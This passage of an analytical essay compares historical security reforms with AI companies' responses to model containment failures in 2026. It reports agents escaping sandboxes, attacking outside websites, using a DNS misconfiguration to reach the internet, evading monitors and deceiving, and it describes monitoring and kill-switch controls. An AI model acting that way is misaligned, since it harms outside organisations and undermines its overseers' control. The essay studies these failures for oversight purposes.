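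The new worms also changed Microsoft's plans for home and office computers. Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update, was planned for 2003. *Windows XP SP2 Released to Manufacturing* (Bekker, 2004) reported that Microsoft decided in autumn 2003 to build major security features into the update, and finished it on 6 August 2004. One of its simplest and most useful changes was to turn on the firewall that Windows XP already had. That firewall would have stopped Blaster, but it was off by default and many users never noticed it, according to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*.

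*Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (Bekker, 2005) estimated from Microsoft's distribution figures that roughly 60% of Windows XP machines had the SP2 update by mid-2005. Businesses were slower to install it because its stricter settings broke some of their programs. A survey of 251 North American companies in early 2005 found the update on only 24% of their Windows XP machines and about 9% of all their PCs, many of which ran older versions of Windows (CRN, *Business Adoption Of Windows XP SP2 Still Low*). In the same survey, 40% of the companies using Windows XP had actively avoided the update (Redmond Channel Partner, *Slow Corporate Rollout for Windows XP SP2*, 2005).

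A Microsoft executive later said that the number of critical flaws found had halved since the update and that machines with it were 15 times less likely to catch malware (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft*). The second figure may overstate the update's effect, because people who install updates are probably more careful in other ways.

### Google's redesign after the 2009 intrusion

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that attackers based in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. On 12 January 2010, Google announced in *A new approach to China* that the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, and that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists.

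Google, like most companies, gave extra trust to any computer on its office network, so an intruder who took over one employee's PC could reach many internal systems. Google replaced this with a system called BeyondCorp, in which being on the office network gives a computer no special access. Each time someone opens an internal service, Google checks who they are and whether their device is one it recognises and considers safe.

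Google made this change slowly, according to Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*. It first spent years installing a digital certificate on each device so that the network could recognise it. Several more years passed before the network could use an inventory of devices to decide what each one could reach. One engineer told a 2013 conference that just working out how many devices Google owned had been a two-year problem, according to iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*.

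Google also didn't want to interrupt people's work, so its engineers wrote a simulator that ran on employees' computers and recorded which connections the new network would have blocked. They moved a computer to the new network only when its records showed that nothing important would break, and they fixed or replaced the programs that caused trouble. Once this process was automatic and most web applications were ready, more than half of the company's devices moved within a year.

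The intrusion's role in this change is less clear than the usual story suggests. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, dates the start of the project to 2010, soon after the attack. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, date the rethink to 2011, list employees' productivity as the first reason and do not mention the attack. They were also promoting a similar product to businesses, which may explain the omission, since easier remote work is a better selling point than a past attack. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the attack in a speech as a story of "how we got it wrong" (Walker, 2022).

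The attack probably won the project support from Google's leaders, and easier remote work helped win over the staff. Peck and colleagues estimate that the productivity gains easily outweighed the costs. Any improvement in security is harder to measure, because Google has published no count of intrusions before and after the change.

### Snowden and web encryption

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. That October, the Washington Post reported that the agency and its British partner were tapping the unencrypted private links that Google and Yahoo each used between their own data centres.

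The large internet companies controlled their own traffic and reacted within months. By September 2013 Google had sped up its plans to encrypt the links between its data centres. In November Yahoo promised to do the same by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft announced similar plans in December. They had a business reason to hurry, since one think tank had estimated in August that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years if foreign customers stopped trusting them.

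The rest of the web belonged to millions of site owners, few of whom had anything to fear from the National Security Agency. Even so, by January 2017 more than half of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. Part of this change was under way before Snowden's disclosures. Google made encryption the default in Gmail in January 2010, the same day it disclosed the Chinese intrusion, and Twitter did the same for its users in 2012. The people behind Let's Encrypt, the free certificate service, began work in 2012 and combined their efforts in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story.

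The dates make it possible to roughly separate the effect of free certificates from earlier influences. About 39% of page loads in Firefox were encrypted when Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Its free certificates can explain hardly any of that share, which came mostly from the earlier trend and from Snowden's effect on large companies. The share then rose by about 11 percentage points in 13 months, and free certificates were the biggest new influence in that period.

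Google's Chrome browser began labeling some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in January 2017, the same month the share passed half. Google had announced the labels the previous September, so a few site owners may have acted early, but the warnings mainly affected the later rise to 81%.

Snowden's disclosures probably led the large companies to adopt encryption a year or two sooner. They didn't give owners of small websites any more money, time or skill to do the same, and without free certificates the web could have stayed mostly unencrypted for several more years.

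### Shocks that changed little

In May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. One of them, Cris Thomas, recalls in *28 Years Later* (2026) that the senators thanked the group and "largely went back to doing what they were doing before."

The testimony was a warning given before anyone had lost anything. It also described a fault in the basic design of the internet, which no company owned and no customer could abandon. Thomas thinks people in charge eventually paid attention, but mostly because attacks began to hurt their own companies. That fits Scott Alexander's view that most people do not accept a danger until it arrives.

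An actual incident may not be enough to change security practice either. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the attackers who broke into Google in 2009 had also hit Yahoo, and that Google had made security a top priority while Yahoo had been much slower to invest. Yahoo later rejected a forced reset of all users' passwords because it feared the inconvenience would drive them to other email services. Hackers stole data on all three billion of its accounts in 2013, and on at least 500 million accounts the next year. The public learned of both thefts only in 2016.

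The mobile operator T-Mobile US suffered two large data thefts, but the second is better evidence that the company was slow to improve its security than that it was indifferent. In August 2021 it found that a hacker had taken personal data on more than 76 million people. In November 2022 somebody else began copying data on 37 million accounts, which T-Mobile did not notice until January 2023. It had promised an extra $150 million for security in July 2022, only four months before the second theft began, and no large company rebuilds its defences that quickly.

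### How long the changes took

The table gives the time from each shock to the decision to change, and then to general use. A change is in general use here once it covers more than half of the relevant machines or traffic.

| Shock | Decision | Months to decision | General use | Months to general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Emergency response centre, December 1988 | About 1 | Software without the worm's kinds of flaw: not by 2003 | More than 180 |
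| L0pht testimony, May 1998 | None that can be traced to it | None | None | None |
| Code Red, July 2001 | Gates memo, January 2002 | 6 | Service Pack 2 on most Windows XP machines, mid-2005 | About 48 |
| Intrusion at Google, December 2009 | New access system, 2010 or 2011 | Up to 24 | Most of Google's devices, between late 2013 and mid-2017 | About 47 to 90 |
| Snowden, June 2013 | Large companies' encryption plans, September to December 2013 | 3 to 6 | Half of page loads, January 2017 | 43 |

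When a shock changed security practice, somebody usually decided to act within a year, but the remedy took about four years or more to come into general use. Most of that time was spent building it and getting people to use it. Google's case is the most discouraging because the company had plenty of money, excellent engineers and its leaders' support, and was changing only its own systems, yet the work took at least four years and perhaps more than seven.

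These figures may understate the lags, because each is measured from the shock that people remember as the cause. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm had already spread through Microsoft's email software to millions of computers. Measured from then, Microsoft took 20 months to decide and about 62 to reach general use. Code Red exploited a buffer overflow, as the Morris worm had 13 years earlier, so one could also measure from 1988.

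Partial remedies can also arrive long before they are widely used. Google made some improvements within a month of discovering the intrusion, and anyone who installed Service Pack 2 in August 2004 had the firewall at once. An organisation that only needs to protect a few critical systems may therefore move faster than these averages suggest.

### What the effective shocks had in common

The shocks that changed security practice had a cause people could identify. Gartner could name IIS, and newspapers could explain that Google's internal links were unencrypted. L0pht's complaint about the whole internet was correct but gave nobody an obvious first thing to fix. An identifiable cause was not enough, though. Within days, experts understood exactly how the Morris worm got in, but programmers kept making the same mistakes for decades.

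Control seems to have mattered more. Microsoft could rewrite Windows and Google could rebuild its network, but nobody could rewrite every version of Unix. The same contrast appears within single cases. After the Morris worm, DARPA quickly set up the CERT Coordination Center, the one thing it could create alone. After Snowden, companies quickly encrypted the traffic they controlled, but the rest of the web did so only after Let's Encrypt made it nearly effortless.

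A threat to revenue helped, but less consistently. It was important at Microsoft, which had ignored its own security staff until customers began to consider other products. Google was willing to lose money after the 2009 intrusion, and announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine even if it had to leave the country. At Yahoo the fear of losing customers worked against security, because managers thought a password reset would annoy people more than a theft they might never hear about. Commercial pressure improves security only when customers can see the danger and dislike it more than they dislike the fix.

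Repetition may be as important as any of these. DARPA acted after a second intrusion, Microsoft after a second worm, and Service Pack 2 became a security release only after two more worms. This pattern is partly an illusion, because there were so many attacks that almost any reform would have followed several of them. But it fits Budd's account of a security team that became increasingly desperate until somebody powerful listened.

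Five cases chosen with hindsight cannot establish a general rule, and a different set might make money or luck look more important. They do suggest what to look for in an AI company after a containment failure. The company controls its own test environments and can usually find out how a model escaped, so it is in a better position than the makers of Unix were in 1988. It is much less certain that customers would leave over an escape that harmed somebody else.

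## How AI companies responded when containment failed

The responses of OpenAI and Anthropic after July 2026 are the first good test of whether careless containment persists. Both companies had money and skilled engineers, and they controlled most of the systems that had failed. Both changed a lot within four months. But on 20 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI model reached the internet from a training environment that should have prevented it. How to judge OpenAI depends heavily on how much weight that second failure gets.

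### OpenAI's first month

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused all runs on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided case by case which work could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes these changes. By then the company had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

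OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the attack. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework, its own rules on dangerous capabilities. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI might have done less if Astra had been weaker.

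OpenAI removed shared services like Artifactory where they might be vulnerable, cut back standing permissions, and required stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes. It also said it designed its new network controls so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet.

Monitoring changed even more. It had not covered the July evaluations, but OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

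OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. The share of the company's total computing is smaller because the rule doesn't cover everything. But the extra computing is ongoing and will grow with the company's research, which makes it a better sign of commitment than a two-week pause.

OpenAI also now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the run unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff understood much of what the agents were doing and still advised against stopping them. The pause rule was probably the most valuable of the August changes, provided that people followed it.

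### What Anthropic changed, and what it had missed

Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests in July. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the set-up of the test environment.

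Anthropic's main addition was a classifier, a program that detects when a model is trying to break out of a test or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than OpenAI's August rule because the run stops without waiting for a person to decide. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach something outside, but found several set-up mistakes that models had used, none of which led to a break-in.

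All of Anthropic's known break-ins had begun in Irregular's environments, so Anthropic wrote rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened hacking safeguards. By default, the test must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, and should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false.

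These precautions are all simple, and Anthropic could have adopted them earlier. The company was paying attention to security in general. In early April, before it knew of any break-in, it prioritized security over other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By Anthropic's account, "What this work missed was evaluations".

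Anthropic's large, well-staffed effort to protect its systems did not extend to the tests where its models ran without safeguards, because the company didn't think of those tests as dangerous. Better security against outsiders will improve containment only if someone also applies it to the tests.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the tasks it uses in training. By spring it was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It froze all changes for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left bad tasks in use.

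Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models could cheat in, to see how such tasks would affect it. In simulated versions of the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models never misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment suggests that removing opportunities to cheat from training tasks would make models less likely to try to break out, although Anthropic acknowledges that cheating in training is not the only cause.

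In mid-August Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have swapped positions, though the contrast was smaller than it appeared. Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for it not to pause its most capable models, and days later OpenAI announced its slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* relays Axios's verdict that OpenAI had "blink[ed] first". But Anthropic was pausing some of its own training that summer, which it disclosed only at the end of the month.

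### The September disclosures

In late September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed further incidents. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, broken into an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, OpenAI had asked Congress to make companies report promptly when a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said that OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

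Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The incidents included sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitors.

That total is alarming but hard to interpret. It includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anybody. Some came from tests that push a model to misbehave. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escape was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, we would expect 15,000 attempts in a million runs. The total also depends heavily on how strictly incidents are filtered. In its own search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million for a closer look and ended with four incidents that it considered serious.

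The dates of the incidents matter more than the total number. Mills places them only in "recent months", so some probably happened before the companies had changed anything. Those would be further evidence of how careless the companies had been, but they couldn't show that the new controls had failed. The images and the government websites are bad for OpenAI's reputation for candour and show that its search was slow, but they are weaker evidence about its response to the July attack.

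### The second escape

The incident of 20 September is much better evidence, because it happened a month after OpenAI announced its new controls. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent used a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's own account, says that OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours.

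Detection was about a thousand times faster in September than in July, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The time responders took after an alert to begin shutting down the runs only roughly halved, from about five and a half hours in July.

The response was also far too slow for OpenAI's new limit, which gave staff about 50 minutes from the agent's first question to pause the run if the alert concerned a critical boundary. An alert about internet access from a training sandbox surely should count. Staff took three times as long. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that American lawmakers were by then pushing for AI "kill switches".

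The escape also casts doubt on OpenAI's August claim that a single compromise would not be enough to reach the internet, since one faulty setting gave an agent limited internet access. Either the new controls had not yet reached that environment or they did not work as designed. The first is quite possible, because OpenAI had only started introducing the stronger requirements and was applying the strictest ones to Astra and to hacking work.

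OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. In early July, it had instead repaired Artifactory and resumed testing within days. A spokesperson told Mills that the new pause was not the first of its kind and would probably not be the last.

### Shelving a model and taking training offline

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for a while, according to a Reuters report on 28 September. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, whose story Reuters was relaying, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

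This was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than any of its pauses, and no law or public accident forced it to act on those particular test results. But the sacrifice is less impressive because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and because the delay was short. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, was already ranking the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

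On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without internet access. Models now practise on saved copies and simulations of the web, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the…* (2026). People at the leading companies had long insisted that this was nearly infeasible, but OpenAI managed it about three months after the Hugging Face attack. Earlier in October, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet might mean moving researchers into "data centers in Iowa or wherever", and doubted that the benefit outweighed the drawbacks for a company acting alone. He was describing a stricter separation than OpenAI's, which cuts off the models but leaves the staff connected.

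The remedy elspood proposed was to remove a whole class of faults. Taking training offline comes closer to that than the July repair did, because a model can't misuse an internet connection that its environment doesn't have.

This kind of failure is still possible. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI set teams of its strongest models to attack the new environment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to find these holes than for an agent in training to find them by accident, but they still existed after three months of expensive work, and nobody knows how many remain.

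In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping research runs. The system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too.

The 35 seconds are counted from when someone decides to use the switch. In June the problem was the decision itself, so a faster switch would not have helped. A less prominent rule in the same set of measures does more to address this, because runs now stop automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. On 20 September, that rule would have shortened the incident from two and a half hours to about 15 minutes, the time detection took.

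These rules apply to research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal use and public release. Once a model passes a safety review for internal use, employees work with it outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. OpenAI monitors all of this use, but at this stage it relies much more on the model's good behaviour. This is hard to avoid if the model is to do useful work, but it means that the strongest containment ends before most people at the company begin using the model.

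The review that allows a model to leave research is therefore very important, and OpenAI is still working out how to do it well. It wants to base these decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that an activity is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company would do so, although it is much easier to tell that a model has failed an alignment test than that a long written argument is inadequate.

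Anthropic took a similar step slightly earlier. In October it disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic therefore also had more failures to report after its August reforms, but as with OpenAI's September disclosures, the late disclosure doesn't prove that the behaviour was recent.

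### How much outsiders can check

Almost everything known about the new controls comes from the two companies. Both have given outsiders access, but mostly to study other things. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research who worked with OpenAI had agreed not to cover its safeguards. The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the attack, so it is not an independent judge of the company.

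Anthropic went further in October, when it gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its findings, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to Hugging Face. This is an improvement on the earlier arrangement. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to base their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

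Better access has not yet given the public much more information. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses those redactions, so readers at least know what they are missing. A review of Anthropic's sandboxes would probably be redacted too, since a detailed account of their weaknesses would help attackers as well as competitors.

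The most useful check would be for an outside team to try to get a frontier model out of the new environments, time how long staff took to stop it, and publish the result without the technical details. Neither company has published such a test. Until one does, the offline environment and the 35-second stop are only promises. The companies have been reasonably open about their failures, so their promises count as some evidence, but a test would be stronger evidence.

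### Whether other companies followed

There is little public evidence that Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers have made similar changes. Meta at least knows about its own accident, in which a model got online. The others may have been silent because they already had better test environments, because they fixed problems privately or because they never looked for any.

The last explanation is plausible for some of them. The Next Web points out that almost no other developer could have run a search as large as Anthropic's, and a company that doesn't search its records will usually have no shock to respond to. Past shocks changed a whole industry only when somebody could impose the remedy or give it away, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can reorganise a competitor's research.

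Several companies hire the same firms to test their models, and those firms may spread some of the new practice anyway. A firm that has to seal and check its environments for Anthropic might find it easier to do so for every client. OpenAI has said it will work with other companies on voluntary standards, but these would do least for the companies with the weakest practice, because those companies are the most likely to stay out.

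### Fast learning or repeated patching

The same sequence of events supports a favourable and an unfavourable account of the two companies.

| Failure | Main changes that followed | Time until the company announced them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, disclosed 21 July | Pauses, stronger sandboxes, wider monitoring | 4 weeks |
| Anthropic finds its first break-ins, 23–24 July | Automatic blocking, rules for outside testers | About 5 weeks |
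| OpenAI's agent reaches a chatbot, 20 September | An 11-day pause, then offline training | About 5 weeks |

The right-hand column gives some support to the view that the companies are learning. After the earlier shocks, remedies took about four years or more to come into general use, whereas OpenAI moved its frontier training offline in about three months. The comparison favors OpenAI, since a set of research clusters is far smaller than the web or even Google's office network, but the difference is still very large. To make their changes, the companies also gave up computing power, delayed research and, in OpenAI's case, postponed a product.

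The left-hand column supports the unfavourable account because every row starts with a failure. The companies often learned of their failures from other people or from each other. OpenAI announced network controls in August, found in September that one bad setting could defeat them, and only then adopted offline training, which would have been the safer choice from the start. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, said the industry had put competition ahead of safety. Some AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they had limited confidence in any set of fixes, because models keep finding methods no human had thought of.

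Bayes' rule helps to show where the two accounts really differ. Start from even odds that containment at these companies never matures, in line with the historical record. Suppose that a response as quick and costly as this one is twice as likely from a company that will mature, which gives a factor of 0.5. If repeats are common even among companies that improve, as elspood's experience suggests, the September escape adds a factor of only 1.2:

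$$1 \times 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$$

The probability that containment never matures is then about 38%. If repeats are three times as common among those that never improve as among those that do, the same calculation gives odds of 1.5 and a probability of 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can accept every fact about the companies' response and still be pessimistic if they see September as a relapse rather than an ordinary setback.

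The ordinary setback seems more likely. OpenAI caught the agent within minutes, stopped far more work than the incident required and then removed the kind of connection that had caused it. The strongest evidence against this reading is that staff were slow to decide to stop, which repeated the human failure of June despite a rule written to prevent it. OpenAI has since taken that decision away from staff when a model reaches the internet. A person may still have to decide when suspicious behaviour stays inside the company's own network, as most of the agents' activity did in June.

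## Who pays for weak security

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up computing power and research time after the failures of July 2026, although most of the known damage fell on other organisations. They may stop making these sacrifices once the alarm fades. A company that considers only its own costs will usually spend less on security than would be best for everyone, even if it is sensible and well run.

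### Why sensible companies spend too little

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Often the people who could prevent an attack are not the people it hurts. In an example Anderson borrows from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might pay $100 for software that keeps viruses off the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field, compares this to air pollution, because someone who burns coal does not bear all the harm from the smoke.

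Buyers also find it hard to tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson explains the effect with George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are on offer, and the price drops to $1,000. A software company that spends money on security its customers can't see is in the same position as the owner of a good car.

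Independent testing should help, but how much depends on who pays the tester. Under the Orange Book, the standard by which Multics earned its B2 rating, the US government tested products that it meant to rely on itself. Under later European and international schemes, the vendor paid and could choose the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under the international scheme and found none of the results satisfactory. The outside investigators who studied OpenAI's July attack were unpaid, which avoids the most serious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has some reason to be agreeable.

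Companies also profit from being early. People want the software that everyone else uses, and switching later is expensive, so the first successful product may take most of the market. Anderson considered it perfectly rational for a company in that position to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would also have made work harder for the outside programmers whose applications made Windows worth buying. The timing of Microsoft's reform fits this explanation, since it came after Windows had won its market and when customers were starting to look elsewhere.

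The argument may be weaker for AI companies, because many customers can easily switch to another company's model. But the companies believe a lead in capability is very valuable, and that belief is enough to make them hurry.

### Disputed cash withdrawals

The classic evidence that liability changes behaviour comes from cash machines. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a withdrawal. After an American court believed a customer over the bank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

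British banks generally denied that their systems could be at fault. They told customers they were mistaken or lying, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe the customer's complaint, and it found the thief only because he confessed. In Sheffield, a police sergeant was suspended for almost a year after somebody withdrew money from an account whose card he had confiscated from a suspect.

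The banks also lost their best information about fraud by dismissing complaints. A bank that must refund every unexplained withdrawal has a reason to find the explanation. A thief in New York copied account numbers from discarded receipts years before two men did the same in England. One British bank didn't stop printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, after Anderson repeated the fraud on television.

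According to Anderson, American banks spent less on security than British ones but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Other differences between the two countries' banks could explain part of the gap, and Anderson was advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. In May 1993, during that case, the banks formally accepted that they had to prove that a customer had authorised a withdrawal.

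### How much a company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, work out how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information if it cares only about its own money. Their model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
- *L* is the company's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all.
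- *z* is the extra spending on security.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The company's expected net benefit is the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

$$[v - S(z, v)]\,L - z$$

Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best spending, *z\**, is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra security:

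$$z^* < \frac{vL}{e}$$

In one simple member of these families, *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1), where *α* measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best spending is then:

$$z^* = \frac{\sqrt{v\alpha L} - 1}{\alpha}$$

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Take *L* = $400,000, *v* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.00001, and assume that somebody is certain to attack. The company expects to lose $200,000 if it does nothing. The formula tells it to spend about $41,000, or 21% of that, which cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 35%. So a company that does exactly what its own interest requires still has more than a one-in-three chance of a breach. A breach alone is poor evidence that managers were careless with their own money.

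The 37% limit does not always hold. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, notes that mathematicians have extended the rule to many other functions, but that others have found exceptions, including some where it is worth spending nearly the whole expected loss. The rule also assumes that the company already has basic security and that even a small extra sum helps. The second assumption fails for a completely isolated network for model weights, because half of one is not much use. If the fixed cost is high enough, the best choice under the model is not to buy the network at all.

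Gordon and Loeb also tried a function for which highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same values of *L* and *α*, a company under this function should spend nothing if *v* is below about 10%, because the information is safe enough, or above about 70%, because the money would achieve too little. An AI company that expects a leading state to break in regardless of the company's defenses might reason this way and spend its money on keeping out criminals.

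### When outsiders bear most of the loss

If the total loss is still $400,000 but 90% of it falls on people outside the company, the company's own *L* is $40,000, and under the formula it should spend nothing. It would stop spending once outsiders bore half the loss. Spending $41,000 would still be worthwhile for society as a whole, because the total damage has not changed.

AI companies are probably closer to a second case, in which the company has a lot to lose but other people have much more. Suppose a breach costs the company $400,000, as before, and costs outsiders another $3.6 million.

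| | Best for the company | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $41,000 | $347,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 35% | 11% |
| Company's expected loss | $141,000 | $45,000 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $1,273,000 | $402,000 |
| Total, including spending | $1,456,000 | $794,000 |

The level of spending that is best for the company and outsiders together is more than eight times what the company would choose. It is also well above the $200,000 that the company expected to lose if it did nothing, so appealing to the company's self-interest won't get it to spend that much. Moving to the right-hand column would leave the company about $209,000 worse off and outsiders about $870,000 better off.

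The example probably understates the gap for a catastrophe. Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for catastrophic losses, because it treats a small chance of an enormous loss as no worse than losing the average amount for certain. Most people would pay extra to avoid the chance of an enormous loss.

### Card fraud after October 2015

American payment cards are a large test of what happens when liability shifts. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who pays for counterfeit fraud in shops. The bank that issued the card had generally paid. From 1 October 2015, the shop would pay if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the data from one purchase can't reuse it.

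The networks had announced the rule before the theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target in late 2013, but the breach did speed up Target's own plans. John Mulligan, its chief financial officer, told senators that the company was bringing forward a $100 million investment in chip technology by more than six months.

Shops installed the terminals fairly quickly. The number of storefronts that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 2.7 million in December 2017, or about six in ten storefronts, according to ATM Marketplace's *Visa charts 70 percent drop in card present fraud post-EMV* (2018). That took about two years from the deadline but roughly six from the first announcements, which is no faster than most remedies that followed earlier shocks.

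Visa's *Card-present counterfeit fraud down by 82% thanks to chip* (2018) gives a very impressive result, but it covers only shops that had the new terminals. The debit card figures compiled by Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, and in the earlier Kansas City Fed briefing are much less flattering:

| Cents lost to counterfeit debit cards per $100 spent in person | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
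|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks such as Visa and Mastercard | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
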